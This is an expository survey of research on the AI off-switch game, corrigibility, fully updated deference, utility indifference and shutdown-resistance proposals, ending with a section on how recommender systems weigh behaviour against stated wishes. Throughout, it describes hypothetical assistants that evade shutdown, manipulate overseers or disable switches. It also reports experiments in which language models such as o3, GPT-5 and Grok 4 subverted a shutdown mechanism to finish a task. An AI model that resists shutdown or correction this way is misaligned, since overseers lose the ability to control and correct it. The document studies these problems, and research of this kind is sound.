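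Carey invented the 10% error rate and the size of the loss, so the example doesn't show how likely such a failure is. It does show that the earlier proof doesn't apply to a faulty assistant, since the proof requires correct beliefs. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as a sign error. He advises making shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the assistant's entire model of what people want. The example with the second route implies that this module would have to stop the assistant from evading the order as well as respond to it.

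### Several rounds and the price of asking

Even an assistant with correct beliefs may ignore an order to shut down if it has more chances to act. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The assistant proposes the bad action first, and the person orders it to shut down. The assistant correctly infers that this action is bad, but it takes the order as a rejection of that action only. Since the other action might be useful in the remaining 99 rounds, the assistant stays on and proposes that one next.

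Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the person a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational person who still says "shut down" must think that nothing else the assistant could do is worthwhile, so the assistant has no reason to stay on. Jeon and colleagues made the same point about other kinds of behavior, that what an act reveals depends on what else the person could have done.

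Longer games also make people less reliable, because a plan with many steps is hard to judge. The assistant could ask about one small step at a time, but questions take up the person's time. In the worked case, a perfect judge raises the average from 2 to 6, so the assistant acts without asking if asking would lower it by more than 4. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks whether it should shut down before it picks up each mug. It would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when to use people's limited attention as a separate problem, without having the assistant infer their preferences.

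The failures that Freedman and Gleave describe are mostly mild. Their assistants tend to pause or propose something else, and are unlikely to take the action that the person rejected. Carey's faulty assistants do take it, because their beliefs about the action are wrong and the order can't correct them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another limit of their model, which assumes that the assistant can get further information only from the person's choice. If the assistant could learn about U in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself whether to act.

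### Learning the person's taste first

The assistant starts with some beliefs about U in the original game, but in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) it learns them from a message. In their example, a cook compares several pairs of risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter and tells the assistant which recipe they prefer in each pair. The assistant estimates the cook's taste from these answers and comes up with a new recipe. It can then use the new recipe, keep the old one, or let the cook decide. The cook errs mainly when two recipes are almost equally good, which is more realistic than the earlier model by Wängberg and colleagues, where a person who errs pursues the exact opposite of what they want.

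| | Assistant is certain of the cook's taste | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cook never errs | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is best |
| Cook sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how often the cook errs |

These results agree with the original game and extend to an assistant that learns from data. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant received 30 imperfect answers. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's taste never deferred, while three others that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that designers shouldn't build assistants on models that produce a best guess without measuring its uncertainty. They count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That makes sense in a game where the person has only one chance to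 step in, but it is a harsh description of a program that picks a recipe without asking.

The tie in the top left cell of the table holds only if communication carries no penalty. With any penalty, an assistant that is certain never defers, even to a cook who never errs.

The way designers collect preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone with conflicting goals, such as a cheap flight and a comfortable one. They may be unable to say that either of two flights is better. If a questionnaire makes them choose, they may pick one flight today and the other tomorrow. The assistant treats this inconsistency as error, and if it is certain of its own estimate, it stops deferring to the person even though they made no mistake.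 The remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options. The comparisons that developers collect to train language models generally don't allow that answer.

### When each side knows something different

In all these versions, the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. But an assistant that has read the files or inspected the code may know things the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that it may then be best for the assistant to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

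In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows whether its code for the job is old or new. All four combinations of operating system version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
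| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so the person presses the switch. On version 2.0, running it would be worth +2 on average, so the person lets it run. The average value across both versions is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only when the code is new. When it waits, the person knows that the code is new, and lets the code run on version 2.0 but not on version 1.0. The average rises to 1.75. Waiting works as a signal only because the assistant runs old code without consulting the person. If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, it could wait every time and the average would be 2.

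More generally, if one side knows everything that the other knows, it can make the decision alone without loss. An assistant that knows less than the person can always defer, and one that knows more never needs to. But Garber and colleagues found that telling the person more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person knows only whether they have version 1 or version 2. If the person knows the full version number, then under the best strategy the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average value goes up, but the person has fewer chances to say no. Telling the assistant less, or letting it send the person one more short message, can also make it defer less often.

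In these games, the assistant bypasses the person only when doing so serves the person better on average. That is less reassuring if the table's values leave out something the person cares about, such as having the final say. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such situations arise in practice. They also assume a single round, no penalty for asking questions, and a person who makes no mistakes.

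### Two assistants and one off switch

Assistants that would each defer alone may not defer together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a marketing manager oversees two assistants, each in charge of one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the combined profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each assistant expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager is noisily rational, with a β of 1.

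If the other campaign is certain not to run, each assistant slightly prefers asking the manager, which is worth 0.49, to launching, which is worth 0.48. But if the second assistant will launch its campaign, the first expects −0.18 from asking and −0.10 from launching, because asking would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first assistant expects to lose money. The second assistant reasons the same way about the first, so both launch without asking.

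The margins are small, and the failure depends on the manager's mistakes. If the manager never erred, asking would again be at least as good as launching for both assistants. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the value of two actions together equals the sum of their separate values. They found the problem in many other cases, including those where the combined value is slightly more or less than the sum.

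### Putting shutdown above the task

Two proposals from 2025 return to Carey's idea of treating shutdown separately. Benavoli and colleagues show that an ordinary reward for obeying a shutdown order isn't enough, because a task worth 101 points outweighs obedience worth 100. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict ranking in which complying with the person's instruction about shutdown comes first, and the task matters only among options that comply. The ranking has to follow what the person says, because an assistant with a fixed preference for being on would resist the shutdown button, and one with a fixed preference for being off would press it.

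*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also keeps the safety objectives separate from the task and ranks them above it, and proves that this guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. One part of the design checks whether the assistant would end up off if it waited and the person said "off". This addresses the failure in Carey's example where the assistant obeys every shutdown order it receives but makes sure that none arrives.

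Taken literally, a strict ranking would make an assistant give up any amount of useful work to avoid the slightest risk of interfering with the switch. It would also keep the assistant from weighing what a shutdown order reveals, so the assistant would stop for the toddler in the car as readily as for an engineer. Designers therefore have to decide who can reach the switch.

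## Whether deference survives learning

The off-switch game showed that an assistant that defers to people because it is unsure what they want has less reason to defer as it learns. Critics of goal inference regard this as a basic flaw because they want an assistant to accept correction no matter how much it knows.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced that property to AI research. On their definition, a corrigible system does at least four things:

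- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They wanted a system with no incentive to resist, rather than one that has the incentive and is held back by penalties. They compare adding penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster whose design will burn the bread. If a system still has the incentive, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

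Soares and colleagues already doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make an AI defer to people. They imagine an AI that has to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect to stop any alarming behavior by telling it they are dissatisfied. The AI would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them, because it is uncertain only about what produces satisfaction, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

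### The argument from fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote that paper, later developed the objection into the problem of *fully updated deference*. Its fullest statement is the article *Problem of fully updated deference* on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment.

Suppose an assistant considers three goals equally likely and believes that people know which one is right. It starts to pursue the first. People then head for the off switch, so it concludes that the first goal is wrong and gives the other two a probability of 50% each. Let a score of 1 be the best result it could achieve if it had known the true goal from the start. With some illustrative numbers, its options are:

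| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the two goals and pursue it (1 if right, −0.5 if wrong) | 0.25 |
| Pursue a compromise between the two | 0.4 |
| Shut down and let people pursue their goal themselves | 0.6 |
| Stay on, learn the goal by watching people, then act | 0.9 |

The assistant would shut down if it did not have the last option, because people know what they are aiming for, and that knowledge more than makes up for their lower ability. With the option, it prefers to stay on, because once it has learned what people know, it no longer has a reason to leave the work to them.

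The learning doesn't have to be reliable. If the assistant learns the goal with probability r and otherwise falls back on the compromise, staying on is worth 0.9r + 0.4(1 − r), which is more than 0.6 whenever r is above 0.4.

The early period, when the assistant still has a lot to learn, isn't safe, because the table describes a choice it makes before that learning. The assistant can't predict which goal it will settle on, but it can predict that it will know more later, and shutting down now would forfeit that knowledge. Making it more uncertain doesn't help, because a longer list of possible goals lowers the value of a compromise but not the value of learning first, as long as watching people can still settle the question.

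Convincing the assistant that it has nothing more to learn from people would not preserve its deference, as Arbital explains. Shutting down was attractive only because people with different goals act differently, and so tend to get what they want. The assistant can learn from any such difference in behavior, and without one, leaving matters to people has no advantage. When no evidence could resolve its remaining uncertainty, the assistant acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible, as if that average were a fixed goal.

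People who realize they gave the assistant the wrong prior face the same difficulty. The assistant would evaluate a new prior using its current one and expect the new prior to lead it to worse conclusions, so it has a reason to resist the change.

### Russell's replies

Scott Alexander describes the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but isn't sure which color that is. When people try to shut it down, they point out that they know the color and the AI doesn't. It asks them, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. The AI cares about a human preference and treats what people say as evidence about it, but nothing they say can count as evidence against making paperclips.

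Russell replied that this AI is completely certain of something false, which should never happen. The AI would need a prior that gives zero probability to every goal except paperclips in a few colors. An AI that starts with a broad, weak prior would approach the truth gradually and meanwhile act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking well before it is certain, when more evidence isn't worth the trouble of getting it. Suppose the assistant in the table is 95% sure of one of its two goals. Pursuing that goal at once is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.925. Certainty would raise this to 1, so a question isn't worth asking if asking it would lose more than 0.075 in value.

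Russell also applied the off-switch game to the plan to stay on and observe. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw nothing wrong with it. If it might do harm, perhaps because the machine is blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it and should let them decide. This is a good answer if a refusal could change the AI's mind. In the table, however, the assistant has already taken the attempted shutdown into account and still expects 0.9 from staying on and 0.6 from shutting down. It would defer only if, in its model, the attempt could mean that its whole list of goals was wrong.

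Russell's third reply is that if the AI's final goal gives people 99.9% of what the true one would, they are probably still far better off than they would be on their own. Alexander is right that such an AI would also resist shutdown, but its resistance would do little damage. Yudkowsky thinks the error would be enormous under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky can show how large the error would be, but Skalse and Abate's theorems about wrong models of people are a reason not to count on it being small.

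Russell and Yudkowsky both see an advantage in specifying how an AI should learn human values rather than specifying the values themselves. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than the values. He objected that people would be unable to shut down an AI with a flawed rule, which is the only case where they would need to. Alexander concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that people can't correct.

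### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose first that one of the assistant's two remaining goals is the right one. If people succeed in shutting it down, they get 0.6 instead of 0.9. Its refusal to shut down serves them well by their own standards, and they lose only the final say. Some people would mind that loss very much, but then the assistant's estimate of what they want should include it.

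Suppose that the true goal is missing from the list, and that confidently pursuing the wrong one would score −1. The assistant makes the same calculation as before and still expects 0.9. Its designers know that the list may be incomplete, so if w is the probability that the true goal is missing, they should value staying on at 0.9(1 − w) − w. This is less than 0.6 once w is above about 16%. If the wrong goal would score −10, the threshold falls to just under 3%. People are also more likely to try to switch the assistant off when something has gone wrong, so w is higher after they try.

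A more intelligent system would not necessarily correct an error in its prior. Learning corrects mistaken beliefs about facts, but the prior determines which goals the system considers possible and what it infers about them from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't supply those assumptions. Designers therefore still have to get the prior approximately right, even if the system is uncertain about goals. Many researchers were interested in corrigibility because they hoped to avoid this requirement.

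Slow learning helps preserve deference for a while. If each year of delay reduces the final result by 5%, the assistant in the table will resist shutdown to finish learning that takes seven years, but not learning that takes eight. It will also give in if it expects to lose more than 0.3 by resisting. Both limits become weaker as assistants become more capable. Even if learning never ends because people's goals keep changing, this only gives the assistant a reason to keep watching people, not to obey them. One can still hope that research on human behavior will keep pace with AI and always provide a good enough prior for the assistants in use at the time.

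Arbital suggests that in a real solution, the assistant would have to believe that its conclusions about the goal will be wrong even after it has allowed for that belief, and that people will do better. This resembles a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus, in which you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. Nobody has yet turned this resemblance into a working design.

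### Good results and human control

An assistant can do what is best for people without leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this distinction precise with the example of a highly competent chatbot that can influence whether its user tells it to stop. It could manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It would shut down exactly when that was best for the user, but a user who came to want simply to be obeyed could not make it obey.

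They define three conditions for controlling a shutdown:

- **Obedience:** the system, along with any other systems it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better on average than carrying on.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not, on average, leave the person below a chosen neutral level.

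If all three conditions hold, the person does no worse than neutral on average. The third condition prevents the system from making itself indispensable, for example by running a power grid so that nobody dares to turn it off. Obedience and vigilance together are also equivalent to a test of control. A system passes if a person who changed their mind about what they wanted, but stayed just as watchful, would still do at least as well as by shutting it down. The conditions don't rule out every kind of manipulation. A system could meet all three and cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were still better off letting it continue.

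Carey and Everitt prove that an assistant in an assistance game will shut down whenever it should if four conditions hold: it knows the person's values, it controls its own shutdown, it knows everything the person has observed, and the person never orders an unnecessary shutdown. A fully updated assistant whose learning has gone well is roughly in this situation. They also give an example in which such an assistant fails the test of control.

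Their own algorithm searches for the most useful behavior that satisfies all three conditions. Its weakness is that vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the person, and designers who could specify that would have little need for the person's instructions. In practice, designers would have to approximate these conditions, perhaps by having the system explain the consequences of its plans and avoid large or irreversible effects.

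### Making a shutdown neither better nor worse

Utility indifference, which Carey considered as a repair for faulty assistants, gives the AI an ordinary goal and switches it to the goal of shutting down when someone presses a button. The method does not use human behavior as evidence. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the aim is for the AI to want to keep the button working, even if it can rewrite itself, without wanting to prevent or cause a press.

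A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't make an AI indifferent to shutdown. The AI has a reason to block the button if the reward is too low, and a reason to get someone to press it if the reward is too high. In the second case, it might deliberately do harm to frighten them into pressing it. Utility indifference therefore adds a correction to the value of shutting down, so that it always equals the value of continuing the task. If the task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the correction is 8. If good luck raises the value of the task to 50, the correction rises to 48.

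Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI will not give up anything to change the probability that someone presses its shutdown button. Until someone does, it works exactly as if nobody ever will, so the design seems to make it no less helpful. But this also means it won't give up anything to prepare for a shutdown. If it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

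It can also make reckless plans. Suppose the AI earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The AI could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the AI considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and the coin lands heads in all of them, it values this plan at 10. It would therefore take risky gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost.

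A later variant, *causal indifference*, has the AI plan for a world in which people order a shutdown and one in which they don't, while ignoring its own influence over which happens. Carey and Everitt find that this gives the AI a reason to keep its other machines under control. The AI still has no reason to tell people what they need to know to give the right order.

### Evidence about what the overseer wants now

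In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) still treats human behavior as evidence, but his assistant uses it to estimate what its overseer would prefer it to do now, including how the overseer would like it to respond to correction. When the overseer presses the off button, the assistant turns off because the overseer wants it to, not because the press has revealed something about a distant goal.

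The argument from fully updated deference has much less force here, because the assistant can judge a plan by predicting how happy the overseer would be with it. If the overseer heard about a plan to resist shutdown, learn more and then take over, they would object, so the plan scores badly. More learning makes this prediction more accurate, and the assistant doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people dislike being lied to or locked out.

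Christiano also thinks that small errors would tend to correct themselves. Even an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of the overseer's preferences can tell that the overseer would like it to have a more accurate one. By contrast, he argues that a slight error in how the assistant infers long-term values in an assistance game can make it and the person adversaries.

The design can make the assistant much less helpful, because it won't carry out a plan that the overseer would reject, even if the plan would have worked. Systems that look only one step ahead usually perform worse than those that plan further. Christiano concedes that the assistant's predictions, like anything a machine learns, could fail in unfamiliar situations. He hopes to find such failures during training by searching for cases that cause them.

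Max Harms doubts that satisfying people's immediate preferences would produce corrigibility by itself. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only ultimate goal, since any other goal could give the AI a reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes this goal as empowering designated people, the "principals", to guide, correct and control the AI. The AI would still have to work out what the principals mean, but it would do their tasks only as part of helping them keep that control.

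Such an AI could be very helpful to its principals, whoever they were. Harms warns that it would be extremely vulnerable to misuse, because it would have no moral goal of its own that could lead it to refuse a harmful order. Harms later added a note that the attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had "failed catastrophically", and in November 2025 published further doubts, including about whether a nearly corrigible AI would help to make itself more corrigible.

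### No preference about how long to run

A designer could change the structure of an AI's preferences instead of what it learns about people. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why agents with ordinary preferences tend to interfere with their shutdown buttons. Under seemingly harmless conditions, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later, but patience also makes it good at long tasks.

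A safe agent must therefore break at least one of the conditions. Thornley has since pursued breaking the condition that preferences are complete. Like the traveler who can't rank a cheap flight and a comfortable one, an agent with a *preferential gap* prefers neither of two options, even if one is slightly improved. Thornley proposes training agents to prefer one course of action to another only when both are the same length. These agents would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run, and the design doesn't require them to infer anything from a shutdown order.

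In experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button that postponed the end of the game. The trained agents chose short and long games about equally often, and did nearly as well as possible in each. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that choosing this way can be very wasteful. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers ten. An ordinary agent would always choose the long game and collect ten, while the trained agent would average 5.5. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins collected. Some loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that extends the game to get more coins also has a reason to resist anyone who wants to end it.

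### Formal proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Nayebi, proposes giving an AI five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to the person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. In the single-round version, the AI earns 1 point for waiting for the person's decision and loses 1 for acting alone or switching itself off. Because deference comes first, the AI waits no matter how much it knows or how unreliable it believes the person is.

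In this design, the AI treats the person's reply as an order, so nothing happens without one. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't imply benefit, since an AI could defer perfectly to a careless overseer and leave people worse off. The proof that people benefit on average assumes that they are vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense and that shutdown is safe. The guarantee also depends on the AI staying as its designers built it. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI that attackers have modified will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

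*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to convert nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, and aims to do so without loss of performance. The AI chooses its actions by predicting the reward it would receive if it could prevent updates without giving up any reward, so it has nothing to gain from actually preventing one. People send corrections through designated channels, and the corrections don't have to persuade the AI. This keeps the AI correctable while it is learning its goal, but people still have to notice that the goal is wrong and send the correction.

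### What a request changes

Thorstad argues that to judge the danger of a catastrophe, researchers should ask whether an AI would keep running after people who feared one had asked it to stop. Much of this work starts instead from whether the AI would rather keep running, which Thorstad considers the wrong question. Thorstad compares the AI to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to.

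As in the off-switch game, a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Suppose an AI expects to gain 10 by carrying on, with a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 instead. Carrying on has an expected value of about 9. If an urgent request to stop raises the chance of disaster to 5%, the expected value falls to −40.5, and the AI should shut down. An AI that cares about people's wishes also has a direct reason not to defy them. Thornley's theorems leave out both effects because they describe an agent that nobody has asked to do anything.

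This is a fair criticism of the theorems, but it doesn't answer the argument from fully updated deference, which starts with people going to switch the AI off. The AI in Thorstad's example shuts down because its prior allows that a request to do so could be a warning of disaster. The paperclip AI would take the same request as a sign that it had the wrong color. Thorstad accepts that an AI might resist if it were badly confused about human preferences or cared little about them, but asks those who expect this to argue for it rather than assume it.

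Thorstad also reexamines a shutdown resistance experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Some of the resistance therefore came from unclear instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. All of these models date from 2025, and nothing serious depended on whether they stopped.

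## When conduct and stated wishes conflict

Many people ask for one thing and keep doing another. The largest record of this conflict comes from *recommender systems*, the software that chooses which videos and posts people see on sites such as YouTube and Instagram. These systems learn mainly from what people click and watch. Economists call preferences inferred from behavior *revealed preferences*, and those that people report when asked *stated preferences*. A recommender is an imperfect example of an assistant that infers people's goals, because the company that runs it also wants advertising revenue, but it still shows what happens when a system gives more weight to behavior than to explicit requests.

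### From a click to a score

YouTube's recommendations originally favored videos that attracted many clicks. YouTube explained in a 2012 blog post that this had rewarded videos for getting people to click, often with a misleading thumbnail, rather than for holding their interest. People choose between thumbnails before they have seen any of the videos. YouTube therefore began to favor videos that people went on to watch.

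Modern systems predict several kinds of behavior at once. The code that xAI published for X, formerly Twitter, estimates the probability that a person will respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a click on "Not interested" −50:

| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
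| Angry political post | 2% | 10% | 1% | 0.02 + 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.52 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25 |

The angry post ranks first. If the person rejects a similar post and the system raises its estimate of another rejection from 1% to 1.5%, the angry post still scores 0.27 and stays on top. At 2%, its score drops to 0.02. The system treats the rejection as evidence for its next prediction, so one rejection may change nothing the person can see. The result depends heavily on the weight given to negative feedback, which the Knight First Amendment Institute noted was high in an earlier formula published by Twitter.

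Designers choose how much weight to give each signal, because behavior alone can't show what it is evidence of. The same act can mean different things in different settings. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a YouTube director named Beaupré said a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone than on a television, where it is harder to give one.

### What YouTube's buttons did

In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla study, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to groups. In four groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and clicking it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals. A control group had a button that did nothing, and another group saw no button.

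Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants then judged about 44,000 pairs, each consisting of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, they counted the recommendation as bad. Mozilla reports how many bad recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the control group:

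| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen 100 unwanted YouTube videos would still see 57 after using the most effective button and 89 after using the least effective. Mozilla points out that users might read the two stronger signals as instructions and the two weaker ones as expressions of taste. Even the clearest instruction, asking YouTube not to recommend a channel, only reduced that channel's videos from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%.

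The percentages are better for comparing the buttons than for judging how bad the problem was. The assistants mostly judged pairs that a computer model had picked to cover a wide range of likely similarity. The model estimated that only about 2.3% of all recommendations in the control group were bad. The test also counted any similar video as a failure, although clicking a button on one horror clip is weak evidence of what someone thinks about horror in general. Mozilla acknowledges this, and adds that people's later viewing may have justified some of the recommendations. YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. So the buttons may have worked as YouTube intended but not as users expected.

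Repeating a request seems to help. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes automated accounts that watched 40 videos on one topic and then used a single control repeatedly. Clicking "Not interested" this way removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. These accounts had stopped watching the topic, so their behavior didn't contradict the request.

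### Watching a video and then rejecting it

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to send TikTok contradictory signals. Each account first watched every video it received on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting). The researchers then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Some of these skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then marked them "Not Interested".

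In a first test with cooking, copies that kept watching cooking videos saw cooking in 30.5% of their videos, compared with 16% for copies that skipped them. Copies that watched and then rejected them saw cooking in only 4.75%, about the same as accounts with no history, so the stated wish outweighed the viewing. In 15 longer runs across the three topics, rejecting videos worked significantly better than skipping them in ten and about equally well in the other five.

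Some of the accounts then went back to watching the topic without rejecting it. Compared with accounts that kept up their negative signals, they saw significantly more of the topic in 11 of 15 runs if they had previously skipped it, and in 5 of 15 if they had rejected it. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Viewing alone doesn't show whether a person has changed their mind or given in to temptation. The difference hardly matters for cooking, but it matters a lot for someone trying to stop gambling. Real users have more varied interests than these accounts and may be less persistent, especially since TikTok puts "Not Interested" in a menu that many people never open.

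### Typed requests

Companies have recently made it easier for people to say what they want. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page that lists the topics the system has inferred a user likes and lets them type in what they want more or less of. The page at first covered only short videos, but by June 2026 it applied to all of Instagram's recommendations. In October 2026, YouTube began letting US viewers describe a feed in their own words, such as one of guided meditations under ten minutes. Viewers can keep three such feeds, or eight with a paid subscription (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*).

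These requests supplement inference from behavior. YouTube's custom feeds require watch history to be on and, according to heise online, also take past viewing into account. YouTube says videos watched in a custom feed join the viewer's ordinary history and may influence the main recommendations. X, by contrast, has moved further toward inference from behavior. When it released its code in January 2026, xAI said it had removed every hand-designed feature and most rules of thumb, relying instead on a model that predicts engagement.

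### What Twitter users said they wanted

Button tests show whether a request works, but not how well the default feed matches what people say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured that match for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then saw all of them in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

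Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher than tweets shown in chronological order, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also favored tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with chronological order. Conduct and stated wishes therefore agreed fairly well in general but conflicted over politics, where an angry tweet can hold the attention of someone who would rather not have seen it.

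Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had less hostility toward the reader's own group but about as much as before toward their opponents. This part of the study was exploratory. It drew on only about 20 tweets per user, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Still, the result suggests that giving people what they ask for can also have drawbacks.

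### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could still serve them badly. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

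Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having two selves, one reflective and one impulsive, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, gets value from the videos, and eventually has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest video. If that video appeals to it, the person goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants.

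Four quantities determine the result. While the reflective self is still interested, each video is worth v on average. Watching any video uses time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each video, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, and the impulsive self wants another with probability p. A visit then has two phases:

- The person watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average until the reflective self has had enough, and gains v − W from each.
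- The impulsive self keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and they lose W on each.

The average length of a visit is the sum of the two phases:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The average benefit to the person is:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no temptation, the person watches five videos and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then tries some changes:

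| Videos on offer | Average length of visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0) | 5 videos | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.833) | 6 videos | 3.0 |
| More tempting (p = 0.5) | 6 videos | 1.5 |
| Still more tempting (p = 0.7) | 7.3 videos | 0.2 |
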